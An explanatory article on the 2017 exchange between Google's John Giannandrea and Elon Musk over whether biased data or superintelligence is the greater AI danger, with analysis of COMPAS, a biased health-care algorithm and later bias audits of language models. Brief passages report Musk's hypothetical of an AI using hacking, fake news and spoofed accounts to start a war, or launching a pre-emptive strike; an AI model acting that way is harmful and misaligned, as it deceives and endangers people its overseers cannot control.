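# John Giannandrea, Elon Musk and the 2017 argument that bias, not killer robots, is the real danger of AI

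## What Musk and Giannandrea said in 2017

John Giannandrea, who then ran search and artificial intelligence at Google, told the journalist Will Knight before a company conference in September 2017 that biased data was the real safety question in AI, and that the prospect of machines far cleverer than people had received too much attention. In *Forget Killer Robots*, published in MIT Technology Review that October, Knight contrasted these remarks with the warnings of Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, who had spent the summer telling state governors and his Twitter followers that AI endangered civilisation. The contrast is an example of a longer dispute over whether to prioritise the harm that existing AI systems do or the risk of a catastrophe.

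Machine learning is a way of building software by fitting it to examples, called training data, instead of writing its rules by hand. If the training data leaves some people out or records unfair decisions, the finished system can repeat the fault. Algorithmic bias means systematic errors or disadvantages that a system's outputs impose on some groups more than others. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every domain. Nobody had built one in 2017, when the systems in daily use did single jobs such as translating a sentence or suggesting a reply to an email. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent catastrophe.

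Giannandrea, a Scot, had worked for most of his career on software that answers people's questions. According to *Meet Google’s artificial intelligence chief* (Rao, 2015), he worked at General Magic, an Apple spin-off that made an early personal assistant in the 1990s, and then at Netscape, where he was chief technology officer. He went on to co-found Tellme, which did voice recognition, and Metaweb, which catalogued the connections between things. Google bought Metaweb in 2010. Giannandrea told Rao, "I think computers are remarkably dumb," and compared a computer to a four-year-old child.

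Musk had helped found OpenAI, then a nonprofit for the responsible development of AI, and according to Quartz he had given millions to research meant to keep the technology beneficial. He had already voiced alarm about AI in 2014, when he likened its developers to people who summon demons and think they can control them (NPR, 2017).

### Musk's warnings, July to September

On 15 July 2017, Musk took questions from Brian Sandoval, the governor of Nevada, at a meeting of the National Governors Association in Rhode Island. Sandoval asked whether robots would take everybody's jobs. According to e-Discovery Team's transcript, *Elon Musk Governor's Interview*, Musk first said that he had seen the most advanced AI and that people should be really concerned. He said that "until people see, like, robots going down the street killing people" they will not know how to react, because it seems "so ethereal".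 He later said he expected robots to do everything better than people, himself included.

Musk said this while arguing that governments should regulate AI before it causes a disaster. Normally, he said, a government sets up an agency only after a lot of bad things happen, the public protests, and many years pass, with much opposition from companies. He thought that was tolerable for cars, aircraft, drugs and food, where failures hurt some people but don't threaten society as a whole. But he called AI "a fundamental risk to the existence of human civilization" and argued that regulators who waited for the first disaster would act too late. He also said that a company that slows down alone will lose to its rivals and face questions from its shareholders, so only a regulator can make all the companies pause until the regulator is convinced that they can safely go on.

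He was vaguer about how AI would bring civilisation down. When John Hickenlooper, the governor of Colorado, asked what political leaders should do, Musk told them first to learn as much as they could. He cited the program from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, that had beaten the best human player of the board game Go as an example of rapid progress. Inverse reported him saying that the most dangerous threat was a "deep intelligence in the network", which could start a war with fake news, spoofed email accounts and fake press releases. Morris (2017), in *Elon Musk Says Artificial Intelligence Is the ‘Greatest Risk We Face’*, described Musk's hypothetical case, in which an AI uses hacking and disinformation to trigger a war and so drive up the value of investments in the defence industry. The danger Musk had in mind was therefore software without a body, and the robots in the street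 were his picture of what it would take to frighten the public.

Researchers objected within days, and one of them made much the same argument that Giannandrea would make later. Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales, told Scharping (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence Experts Respond to Elon Musk's Dire Warning for U.S. Governors*, that Musk's remarks were alarmist. Walsh agreed that governments should start regulating AI at once, but said the rules were needed for "the stupid AI we have today", and listed biased algorithms first.

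Musk's quarrel with Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, drew more notice. Zuckerberg said in a live broadcast that month that warnings of doomsday were "pretty irresponsible". Musk replied on Twitter on 25 July that he had talked to Zuckerberg about AI and that Zuckerberg's "understanding of the subject is limited" (Fortune, 2017). A week later, on a Tesla earnings call, Musk tried to calm the dispute. *Elon Musk Thinks Governments Should Study Artificial Intelligence* (Korosec, 2017) printed his statement in full. He wanted governments to gain "insight" into AI and then decide which rules public safety required. He said he was not asking anyone to stop developing AI and complained that people had attacked a straw man. This was milder than what he had told the governors, when he called for regulators with the power to make companies pause.

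On 11 August, while Kim Jong Un was threatening a missile strike on Guam, Musk wrote on Twitter that AI carried "vastly more risk than North Korea". He attached a picture with the caption "In the end the machines will win" (Segarra, 2017, *Elon Musk*). In another tweet he again argued for regulation. Nobody likes it, he wrote, but governments regulate cars, planes, food and drugs because they can endanger the public, and should treat AI the same way.

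On 4 September, Musk responded to Vladimir Putin's claim that the country that led in AI would rule the world. He tweeted that competition between states for superiority in AI was, in his opinion, the most likely cause of a third world war. He added that one of the AIs might start the war if a pre-emptive strike looked like the most probable path to victory. *Elon Musk Believes This Will Be the Most Likely Cause* (Gajanan, 2017) collects the tweets. The two fears are different, though neither requires a superintelligence. A war over who leads in AI needs only governments that distrust each other, while a war that an AI starts needs a government that has put a machine in a position to launch weapons.

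### Three meanings of "killer robots"

By the autumn of 2017, "killer robots" could mean at least three things: autonomous weapons, which attack without a person deciding on each strike; robots that turn on people, as in Musk's street scene; and a hostile superintelligence, which might have no body. Much of the confusion about who disagreed with whom comes from mixing up these meanings.

In August 2017, Musk signed an open letter to the United Nations about autonomous weapons. According to Conn (2017), in *Leaders of Top Robotics and AI Companies Call for Ban*, the signatories were founders and chief executives of nearly 100 companies in 26 countries. In *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (Future of Life Institute, 2017), they warned that such weapons would let armies fight on a larger scale than ever and faster than people can comprehend, that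 despots and terrorists could use them against innocent populations, and that hackers could make them misbehave. They asked the states that belong to the convention, a treaty restricting arms such as mines and blinding lasers, to prevent an arms race and find a way to protect everyone. The letter does not contain the word "ban", and Morris (2017), in *Elon Musk and AI Experts Call for Total Ban on Robotic Weapons*, pointed out that the demand for one came from the press release.

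Toby Walsh, who had called Musk an alarmist a month earlier, organised the letter. Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, two of the founders of DeepMind, also signed it. So prominent people inside Google, and one of Musk's sharper critics, agreed with him about killer robots in the literal, military sense. Telling the public to forget killer robots of this kind would have contradicted DeepMind's founders as much as Musk. The letter does not mention superintelligence.

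### Giannandrea at TechCrunch Disrupt

Giannandrea made two interventions that September, and later accounts tend to treat them as one. On Tuesday 19 September he appeared on stage at TechCrunch Disrupt, a technology conference in San Francisco, and complained of "a huge amount of unwarranted hype around AI right now". He said it was "unwarranted and borderline irresponsible" to leap to the assumption that somebody was going to produce a superhuman intelligence, and then worry about the ethical problems that would follow. Most reports leave out his reason. Manning's *Google's A.I. Chief Claps Back at Elon Musk's A.I. Doomsday Predictions* has the fullest version of the sentence, in which he objects that such talk makes people who do not understand the technology very concerned, and that they do not focus on its good effects.

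*Google’s AI Chief Is ‘Definitely Not Worried About the AI Apocalypse’* (Huddleston, 2017) quotes Giannandrea as "definitely not worried about the AI apocalypse". According to IBTimes UK's *Google's head of artificial intelligence is not concerned*, when asked about his earlier comparison of AI to a small child, he rated it lower still, saying "They're not nearly as general purpose as a 4-year-old child." This puts AI well below a preschooler, though Huddleston took it as comparing the two. Giannandrea also told the audience that the technology should "augment the human intellect, not replace it", which MacDailyNews' *21 minutes with the Apple’s new Head of Machine Learning* (2018) quoted the following April, after Apple had hired him away from Google.

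Some of what Giannandrea said was less dismissive. Teslarati quoted him as saying that the danger was "perfectly reasonable to discuss", but he objected to the belief that it was inevitable. He granted that powerful technologies have unintended consequences and that people can use them for good or evil. The objection about inevitability only partly answers Musk. Musk had posted a picture in which the machines win in the end, but he had also spent two months asking for regulation, which implies he thought the outcome could be changed.

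Neither Manning nor Huddleston quotes Giannandrea on biased data. At Disrupt, he contrasted fear of superintelligence with the benefits of AI. He did not contrast it with the danger of bias until a week later.

### The symposium and Knight's report

On 26 September Google held a symposium in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for People + AI Research (PAIR), its programme on how people and AI systems work together. Giannandrea gave an opening talk to about a hundred people, perhaps half of them Google staff. The best account of the talk is the live notes that the writer David Weinberger took for Joho the Blog's *[liveblog] Google AI Conference*. Weinberger warns readers that he expected to miss points, paraphrase badly and mangle other people's words.

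Two parts of the talk bear on bias. On interpretability, the ability to tell why a system gives a particular output, Giannandrea showed a picture that an image-recognition system had labelled as a fireboat, along with the part of the picture that had led to the label, the jets of water. He said Google needed to invest in tools for understanding its models and was "just getting started". On controllability, he explained that these systems learn from data that people have labelled, and that Google had been "putting a lot of effort into using inclusive data sets". He showed a tool for inspecting what a data set contains. One example was a collection of sketches in which people from different cultures had drawn a chair in different ways. A system trained on only one country's chairs would presumably do worse on the others. The word "bias" does not appear in Weinberger's notes on the talk, but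 given how he describes them, that is weak evidence that Giannandrea didn't use it.

Knight spoke to Giannandrea before the conference began, and built his report on three passages of quotation. Everything between them is Knight's own.

In the headline and opening line, Knight or his editors wrote that bias is the real AI danger and that Google's AI chief "isn't fretting about super-intelligent killer robots", a phrase that combines two of the three meanings. In his first quotation, Giannandrea said "the real safety question, if you want to call it that," was that "if we give these systems biased data, they will be biased". The words "if you want to call it that" suggest he was unsure that "safety" was the right word for the problem.

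Knight then explains why bias matters more as machine learning spreads into medicine and law and into the hands of people with less technical training. Giannandrea asks for openness about training data and a search for the biases hidden in it. He also discusses "black box" systems sold to support medical decisions, whose workings are secret or too complex to follow. If the buyer cannot find out how such a system works or what data went into it, he says, "then I wouldn't trust it".

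The middle of the article consists of Knight's own reporting and commentary. He cites COMPAS, a secret program that scores defendants on their likelihood of reoffending. He doubts that publishing the data or the algorithm will always be enough, since many of the most powerful techniques are too complex to examine closely, and he adds that Google, as a seller of AI services, has its own reasons to care. He also describes the work of two other speakers at the symposium, Maya Gupta of Google, who was trying to build less opaque algorithms, and Karrie Karahalios of the University of Illinois, who had found that Facebook's users generally do not understand how it filters the posts they see. He then raises the possibility that algorithms are already distorting medical care and criminal justice, and Knight himself writes that this is "surely a lot more important than killer robots, at least for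 now".

Knight is also the one who then brings up Musk. He calls Giannandrea "a voice of reason" among "more fanciful warnings" and cites Musk's remarks on North Korea and the third world war. He then quotes Giannandrea for the last time. Giannandrea objects to the assumption that "we will leap to some kind of super-intelligent system" that makes humans obsolete. He understands the concern, but thinks it has had "way too much airtime", and sees "no technological basis as to why this is imminent at all".

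These quotations amount to an argument. Giannandrea stated that biased data makes biased systems and that superintelligence was not imminent. He only implied that attention should therefore go to bias, by calling it the "real" question and complaining about airtime. He did not say how anyone should divide money or research effort, or that superintelligence could never come. He mentions neither Musk nor killer robots in the words Knight quotes.

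### How the press made it a rebuttal

Headlines had paired the two men before Knight did. Slashdot's *Google's AI Boss Blasts Musk's Scare Tactics on Machine Takeover* reproduces the title and opening of Mark Bergen's Bloomberg report on the Disrupt interview. Bergen called the remarks one of the clearest criticisms anyone had made of Musk, but wrote in the same sentence that Giannandrea had been "carefully leaving him unnamed". Manning's headline described Giannandrea as clapping back at Musk, but Manning conceded in the article that Giannandrea "did not specifically name anyone". It was fair to infer that he meant Musk, because Musk was the most visible person giving such warnings and "borderline irresponsible" is close to what Zuckerberg had said about him in July. Not every newsroom drew that inference in its headline. Axios' *Google AI chief* (2017) instead carried the observation that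 computers are not as smart as children.

Knight's report also circulated under a second headline, which a blog at CSUN, a Californian university, reposted. In that version, Google's AI chief tells readers to "forget Elon Musk's killer robots, and worry about bias in AI systems instead". Knight does not quote Giannandrea telling anyone to forget killer robots. Attributing the robots to Musk is also not quite accurate. He had used killer robots as an image of what would alarm the public, but had told the governors to worry about software in the network. The killer robots he wanted the United Nations to deal with were weapons, and DeepMind's founders wanted the same.

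HotHardware's *Google’s AI Chief Isn’t Buying Elon Musk’s Skynet Rise Of The Machines* reported that Giannandrea felt Musk's warnings were "way overblown", but that is the reporter's paraphrase, as is Manning's "way overhyped". Giannandrea is quoted directly as calling the fears "unwarranted", the people who held them "unreasonably concerned", and the talk "hype and soundbites". The paraphrases are close in meaning, but "overblown" suggests a judgment about the size of the danger, and most of what Giannandrea said was about its timing and the way people talked about it.

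Manning guessed that Musk was already composing a tweet in response. No direct reply from Musk to Giannandrea is known, but the following February he did answer another sceptic, accusing the Harvard professor Steven Pinker of not understanding the difference between narrow and general AI (Morris, 2018, *Elon Musk Blasts Harvard’s Steven Pinker Over Comments Dismissing the Threat*).

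## How biased data produces biased decisions

Giannandrea's claim that biased data makes biased systems is the easiest part of his argument to test, because researchers have examined several systems used to judge real people. He was mostly right, but "biased data" can refer to several faults, and in one of the best-documented cases the records were accurate and the harm had another cause.

Suppose a county wants to predict which defendants will commit another crime. It starts with files on past defendants, which record what officials knew at the time, such as age and previous arrests, and what happened afterwards. A developer uses these files to train a program, which predicts an outcome for each person, compares it with the recorded outcome, and adjusts its internal numbers until its predictions are as close as possible on average. The program can then score new defendants. Somebody picks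 a cut-off score, and a judge may treat defendants above it more harshly than those below it.

This can go wrong at every step. The files may be unrepresentative. Weinberger's live notes on the Google symposium, *Blaise Agüera y Arcas on the source of bias* (2017), include a harmless example from the machine vision researcher Antonio Torralba, who found that almost all the handles in online pictures of mugs are on the right. The recorded outcome may also differ from what the county cares about, since its files show who was arrested, not who committed a crime. Telling a program to minimise average error can also cause problems, because it can achieve a low average while doing badly on a small group.

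The harm a mistaken score does also depends on how people use it. Chouldechova (2017) points out in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that some American courts use risk scores to decide who should get help to stay out of trouble. A mistakenly high score there gets someone help they don't need, but in a bail hearing it may keep them in jail.

### COMPAS and the two meanings of fair

COMPAS, the secret program that Knight cited, scores defendants from 1 to 10. The company Northpointe sold it to American courts. According to *Machine Bias*, the 2016 ProPublica investigation that made the program notorious, the scores are based on 137 questions that defendants answer or officials fill in from criminal records.

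Reporters at ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, tested the program from the outside, and *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes their method. They used a public records request to get the scores of everyone assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. They kept those the county had scored before trial and matched them to later court and jail records by name and date of birth. They counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, and a score of 5 or more as a prediction that the person would reoffend.

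| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| People with two years of records | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Reoffended | 51% | 39% |
| Share of those flagged who reoffended | 63% | 59% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| Miss rate | 28% | 48% |

The false positive rate, the share of people who did not reoffend but whom COMPAS had flagged as higher risk, was nearly twice as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. The miss rate, the share of reoffenders whom COMPAS had rated low risk, was higher for white defendants, an error in their favour.

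Northpointe replied that a given score meant the same for both groups. The third row of the table roughly supports this, since a judge could expect about six in ten flagged people to reoffend, whatever their race. ProPublica answered that this was the view of the judges who used the product, and that things looked very different to defendants, particularly those wrongly marked as future criminals.

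Both sides had their numbers right. Chouldechova, a statistician at Carnegie Mellon University, showed that the two kinds of fairness usually cannot go together. Call the group's reoffending rate p, and the share of flagged people who do reoffend PPV (positive predictive value). Then:

false positive rate = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × (1−miss rate)

Suppose a program has a PPV of 60%, meaning that 60% of the people it flags reoffend, and a miss rate of 35%, meaning that it fails to flag 35% of reoffenders. In a group of 1,000 defendants, half of whom reoffend, it flags 325 of the 500 reoffenders. Since those 325 are 60% of everyone flagged, it also flags about 217 of the 500 people who do not reoffend, a false positive rate of about 43%. In a second group of 1,000, 30% of whom reoffend, it flags 195 of the 300 reoffenders and 130 of the 700 people who do not reoffend, a false positive rate of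 about 19%. The PPV and miss rate are the same in both groups, but someone who will not reoffend is more than twice as likely to be flagged in the first group.

The conflict disappears if the two groups reoffend at the same rate or if the program never makes a mistake. Otherwise, someone has to choose between the two kinds of fairness. Chouldechova calculated that lowering the false positive rate for Black defendants to the white rate, while keeping flags equally reliable for both groups, would require the program to miss about 70% of Black reoffenders. The alternative is to let a flag indicate a somewhat different likelihood of reoffending for each group, for instance by giving each its own cut-off, which Chouldechova thought might be preferable in some cases.

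Cleaner data would help only partly. Some of the gap between 51% and 39% may come from policing, because the records show arrests. According to FBI figures that Chouldechova cites, police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes, so many people recorded as not reoffending may not have been caught. If police catch offenders in one group more often than in the other, the recorded gap is wrong. But if any real difference remains after correcting for this, so does the conflict.

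*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) reports that an error in ProPublica's data processing had inflated the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The error also affects the share of flagged people who reoffended, but it hardly changes the false positive and false negative rates, so the main finding still holds.

COMPAS is therefore weaker support for Giannandrea's argument than Knight's use of it suggests. The unequal errors are real, and persisted when Chouldechova adjusted for age, sex, previous offences and the seriousness of the charge. But outsiders cannot trace them to the data Northpointe used, and the error rates would have differed somewhat even with perfect records.

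### A health-care algorithm with the wrong target

Knight also raised the possibility that algorithms were already distorting medical care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) later showed that one was doing so. American hospitals and insurers use commercial software to choose patients for programmes that offer extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this kind score roughly 200 million people a year. The researchers had unusual access to one of the most widely used tools, and could see its inputs, its outputs and what its makers had built it to predict.

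The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically put forward anyone whose score was above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, 26.3% more than white patients' average of 3.8. Black patients therefore had to be considerably sicker than white patients to get the same score.

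The algorithm, which did not use race, was designed to predict how much each patient would cost in the following year, on the assumption that sicker people cost more. They do, but $1,801 less a year is spent on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The researchers suggest several reasons, including the difficulty of getting to a clinic or taking time off work, distrust of doctors, and discrimination by them. Black and white patients with the same score went on to cost almost the same, $5,147 and $4,995 respectively at the median score. The paper concludes that "accurate prediction of costs necessarily means being racially biased on health".

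In a simulation, Obermeyer and colleagues replaced healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until Black and white patients at the threshold were equally sick. The Black share of patients selected for extra help rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. They also fitted new programs to the hospital's data, changing only the target. When the target was total cost, 14.1% of the patients in the top 3% were Black. That share was 21.0% when the target was avoidable costs, such as emergency visits, and 26.7% when it was chronic conditions.

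Doctors had the final say over many of the patients but did little to correct this. Of the patients who entered the programme, 19.2% were Black. The share would have been 18.3% if the hospital had picked patients at random from each band of scores, and 26.9% if it had picked those with the worst predicted health in each band.

### Whether bias is a fault in the data

The cost records were accurate and complete, so this case is a good test of an objection that appeared in the same month as Knight's report. Miessler (2017), in *It's Not Bias When Artificial Intelligence Tells Us Something True and Uncomfortable*, argued that a system is biased only if its training data fails to represent reality, and that if people dislike a result based on accurate data, that is their problem. One of Miessler's examples is a program that recommends skin-whitening products to women in Shanghai. Critics in San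 Francisco might call it racist, but many of the women may want the product. Miessler expected that companies would come under pressure to suppress such results, and that those that did would lose customers to rivals that didn't.

This is partly correct, since an unequal result does not prove that anything is wrong with the data, as the arithmetic behind COMPAS shows. But the health-care algorithm had accurate data and still failed, because it predicted whose care would be expensive when the hospital wanted to know who was ill.

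Even a correct record can be the product of discrimination, as Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus point out in a 2020 comment in *Nature* (reprinted in Stoyanovich and Wood's course reader, *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*). Someone with a disability may fail to repay a loan because employers refused to hire them. The lender's record of the default is true and may even predict the next one, but that doesn't mean the lender should act on it. Greater accuracy won't settle whether it should.

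Researchers had a more heated version of this argument in June 2020. A program called PULSE sharpened blurry portraits by generating realistic faces that matched them. Given a pixelated photograph of Barack Obama, it produced the face of a white man. Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, wrote on Twitter that "ML systems are biased when data is biased", and that the same system would make everyone look African if its developers trained it on pictures from Senegal. Timnit Gebru, a leading AI fairness researcher, replied: "You can’t just reduce harms to dataset bias." The Gradient reproduces the exchange.

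LeCun had a good case on PULSE itself. VentureBeat's *A deep learning pioneer's teachable moment on AI bias* reported that part of the data set contained far more white men and women than Black women. But even here the data may not be the whole explanation. El Mahdi El Mhamdi, another researcher, argued that a program trained on the entire American population would still make almost everyone look white if its developers told it to minimise the average squared error.

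LeCun protested that he had never said data was the only cause, and listed five: the data, the features that developers select from it, the design of the model, the objective, and the way people use the result. He still held that data was the main cause in modern systems, which learn their own features from raw inputs. Charles Isbell, a computer scientist, objected that this view takes responsibility away from designers, who then have less reason to examine their own assumptions. The health-care algorithm is evidence for Isbell's view, because adding more Black patients to its training data would not have helped while it still predicted cost. Giannandrea, like LeCun, named one cause of bias in a way that a listener could easily take to mean it was the only one.

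### Disclosure, inspection and constraints

Giannandrea asked for openness about training data and a search for the biases hidden in it. Developers usually disclose such information in a model card, a document published alongside a model to describe it. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) collected 461,181 model cards from Hugging Face, the largest public library of models. Only 14% had a section on risks or limitations, and about 85% of those sections contained nothing of substance, mostly because the developer had left the standard template blank. Disclosure also helps only if readers recognize the problem. The health-care industry's use of cost was public, and the Society of Actuaries had judged ten leading algorithms by how well they predicted cost.

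Inspection is more promising, provided that inspectors check the target as well as who is in the data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) presents AEquity, a tool for doing this before anyone builds the final system. Its developers tested it on the problem of cost and need. They compared total costs, avoidable costs and chronic conditions as possible targets, using a sample of 1,024 patients that was balanced by race and made up 3% of the available data. They report that this sample was enough to identify the least biased target.

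At the symposium, Maya Gupta proposed another approach: adding constraints to the fitting that rule out some of a program's possible settings in advance, such as any that make a system less accurate in India than in the United States, or any that lead a college to accept a smaller share of applicants from one country. The program then uses the best of the remaining settings. In one of Gupta's examples this reduced accuracy somewhat, as one would expect, since the best settings overall may be among those ruled out.

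According to Weinberger's notes, Gupta also acknowledged that a developer cannot equalise results for men and women without knowing who is a man and who is a woman, that people may have good reasons not to disclose this, and that individuals do not always fit into categories. In Weinberger's paraphrase, Gupta's attitude was that people should say what they want and the engineers would do it. The engineers cannot always do it, because Chouldechova's identity makes some combinations of constraints impossible to satisfy. Constraints also do not help if an algorithm is predicting the wrong thing. Requiring the health-care algorithm to predict costs equally accurately for Black and white patients would have changed almost nothing, because it nearly did so already.

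### Language models in hiring and medicine

The systems Giannandrea had in mind each did one job. Employers and hospitals now also use large language models, which first learn from enormous amounts of text, including the prejudices in it, and are then trained further to shape how they respond. If biased data always produced a biased system, all these models should show the prejudices in the text.

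In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested this with a method that economists have long used on human employers. They wrote pairs of job applications that were identical except for the name, which was typical of either Black or white Americans, and prompted 14 models to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to a phone interview. They tested each model on 24,024 pairs. The oldest, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, answered yes to white-sounding names 2.12 percentage points more often, slightly larger than the 1.6-point gap that an earlier field experiment found at 108 large American companies. Every model from 2024 or later showed either no significant gap or a gap of up to 3.01 points in favour of Black-sounding names.

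The researchers suspect that later training first overcorrected the bias and then brought it closer to neutral, but they did not test that explanation, and their trend starts from a single model. They also regard a preference for Black applicants as unequal treatment.

Other hiring tests give worse results. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested six models that anyone can download, varying the wording of the job advertisement. Assertive wording lowered the models' scores for women, and wording that hinted at excluding outsiders greatly lowered their scores for non-white candidates. The prompts stated each candidate's group outright, and that label was the main cause of the difference. So a model that passes a test using candidates' names may fail one that uses labels or a different advertisement. This also matters for the law, since New York City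 requires bias audits of automated hiring tools.

In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) tested whether models repeat a well-documented human failing, the undertreatment of pain in Black and Hispanic patients. They gave 17 models, in 24 configurations, the same cases with the patient's race and sex changed, sometimes stated and sometimes only implied by a name. After correcting for the number of comparisons, they found no significant differences in any of the 1,386 they made. The pain ratings were equivalent to within one point on a ten-point scale. The opioid results are less reassuring, because the first of their two studies could not exclude differences of about 20 percentage points. The choice of model mattered far more than the patient's race. The same white male patient received the higher opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses,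 depending on the configuration.

Young and Matthews also summarise audits that did find bias, including one of emergency triage in which changing the patient's gender changed between 9.9% and 43.8% of the answers. Such figures need careful interpretation, because language models often give different answers to the same question. The overall evidence is mixed, and Giannandrea's "will be biased" is too strong for these models. Training on biased text makes bias likely, but further training can reduce or reverse it.

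### Bias among recorded harms

Rao and colleagues compared the risks that developers describe in model cards with 869 cases in the AI Incident Database, a collection of press reports about AI systems that failed or hurt people. "Discrimination and toxicity" made up 44% of the risks that developers described and 27% of the recorded harms. It was the largest category of harm, slightly ahead of system failures (24%) and malicious uses such as fraud (22%). Cases of an AI pursuing its own goals made up less than 1%.

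The 27% is a rough figure. The category includes abusive or offensive output as well as discrimination, and the researchers used a language model to sort the cases. The database also gives every incident equal weight, so an embarrassing image search counts as much as an algorithm that ranks millions of patients. It can only include what reporters hear about, and a Black patient whom the health-care algorithm passed over would have had no way of knowing.

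## Whether superintelligence was near, in 2017 and since

Giannandrea told MIT Technology Review that he saw "no technological basis" for thinking superintelligence imminent, which is a claim about timing. The debate around him conflated this with two other claims, that superintelligence would not come by a sudden leap and that nobody needed to worry about it yet. Any of these can be true while the others are false. Superintelligence might be forty years away and still arrive suddenly, within months of machines becoming able to do AI research. And a danger forty years away may need work today, if the work takes long enough.

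Giannandrea's only outright claim was that superintelligence was not imminent. He objected to people assuming that there would be a leap to superintelligence, which is weaker than saying that there could not be one. He never quite said that nobody should worry yet, but he came close when he complained about the airtime the subject got and called the talk "borderline irresponsible".

Giannandrea's evidence was that the machines of the day were less versatile than a four-year-old child. He knew these systems well and was surely right about them, but the comparison doesn't show how fast they were improving. We know roughly when a four-year-old will be an adult because we have watched so many children grow up, but nobody had watched a machine develop to an adult's level of ability.

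Musk had not called superintelligence imminent that summer either. In June 2017 he commented on a survey whose respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would outdo people at everything by about 2060. International Business Times' *Will Robots Take Your Job?* reproduces his tweet. He thought 2030 to 2040, then 13 to 23 years away, was more likely because progress was exponential, and he hoped he was wrong. He and Giannandrea disagreed less about whether such machines were imminent than about what to do in the meantime.

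### What the evidence supported in 2017

The best evidence on expert opinion was a survey by Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). They contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352 answered in May and June 2016. The respondents estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this within 45 years and a 10% chance within nine.

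Machines could outperform human workers without being superintelligent. Survey respondents also gave a median 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than people at every task two years after reaching that point. Multiplying the two figures gives about a 1% chance of superintelligence by 2027. This estimate is crude because someone who expects machines to catch up early may also expect them to pull ahead fast, so the real figure could be several times higher. It would still be low, which supports Giannandrea on timing.

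The respondents were more divided about an "intelligence explosion", in which AI takes over AI research and improves very quickly. Half thought the argument for it was probably wrong, 29% thought it was probably right, and the rest thought the chances were about even.

These numbers may not be reliable. When Grace and colleagues asked some of the respondents when machines would be able to do every occupation, rather than every task, they got even odds in 122 years instead of 45. That makes little sense, since a machine that can do every task can do every job. Respondents who had taken their first degree in Asia expected machines to surpass people in 30 years, and those from North America in 74. Other surveys gave similar dates, but that agreement doesn't make them accurate. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, asked four groups of experts in 2012 and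 2013 about a less demanding standard, and found even odds around 2040 to 2050, with superintelligence less than 30 years later. Horowitz (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, reports a survey from late 2019 that again gave 50% by 2060.

Three months before Giannandrea spoke, Google researchers published *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT and later language models. They built it to translate sentences. Most leading systems of the time worked through a sentence one word at a time, and each step had to wait for the one before. For each word, a transformer calculates how relevant every other word is and uses the results as weights when it combines information from them. During training it can do this for all the words at once, so developers can make full use of chips that do many calculations in parallel.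 The larger version trained in three and a half days on eight chips. It used about a sixth of the computing that an earlier Google system had needed for English to French, and it translated better.

The paper makes no claim about general intelligence. Apart from translation, its most ambitious test was parsing the grammar of English sentences. A reader that summer would have learned that large language systems had become cheaper to train, but could not have known how far that would go.

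DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, announced on 18 October, three weeks after the Google symposium, was more obviously striking. Silver and Hassabis (2017) report in *AlphaGo Zero* that the program began with random moves and no human games to learn from. It played against itself using a neural network and a search through possible moves, adjusted the network to predict the moves and the winner, then played again with the improved network. After three days it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

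This was a kind of leap, from knowing nothing to beating the best people in a few days. But Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so a program can practice by playing millions of simulated games. Most of what people do can't be practiced this way. Go is therefore better evidence about how well experts predict AI progress than about whether superintelligence was near. Metz (2018), in *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots*, recalls that even top researchers had expected machines to need another decade to master the game, and that Yann LeCun called such a machine unlikely two weeks before DeepMind unveiled the original AlphaGo in January 2016.

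A careful observer at the end of 2017 could have concluded that superintelligence within a few years was very unlikely, that a leap was possible, and that nobody could predict the timing of either well. Those conclusions did not justify calling the worry borderline irresponsible. The median respondent to the survey gave a 5% chance that machines able to outdo people at everything would have an "extremely bad" long-run effect, with human extinction as the example.

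### Musk's reply to the experts, and his own dates

Musk answered the sceptics on 11 March 2018 at South by Southwest, a festival in Austin, Texas. Engadget's *Witnessing the Church of Elon Musk* (2018) noted that his pauses got shorter when the talk turned to AI. He said AI experts "think they know more than they do" and dismiss the possibility of a machine much cleverer than themselves because they find it unwelcome. His explanation fits the survey badly. The researchers had given even odds that machines would surpass them at everything by about 2061, so they had hardly discounted the idea, though they disagreed with him about when it would happen.

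Musk also distinguished the AI of the day from the AI he feared. In *Elon Musk Warns 'AI Is Far More Dangerous Than Nukes'*, Syrmopoulos quotes him as saying that narrow AI, which does one kind of job, would cause job losses and bring "better weaponry" but was "not a species-level risk", whereas digital superintelligence was. Giannandrea could have accepted Musk's view of narrow AI. The harms Musk lists in the quotation do not include biased decisions.

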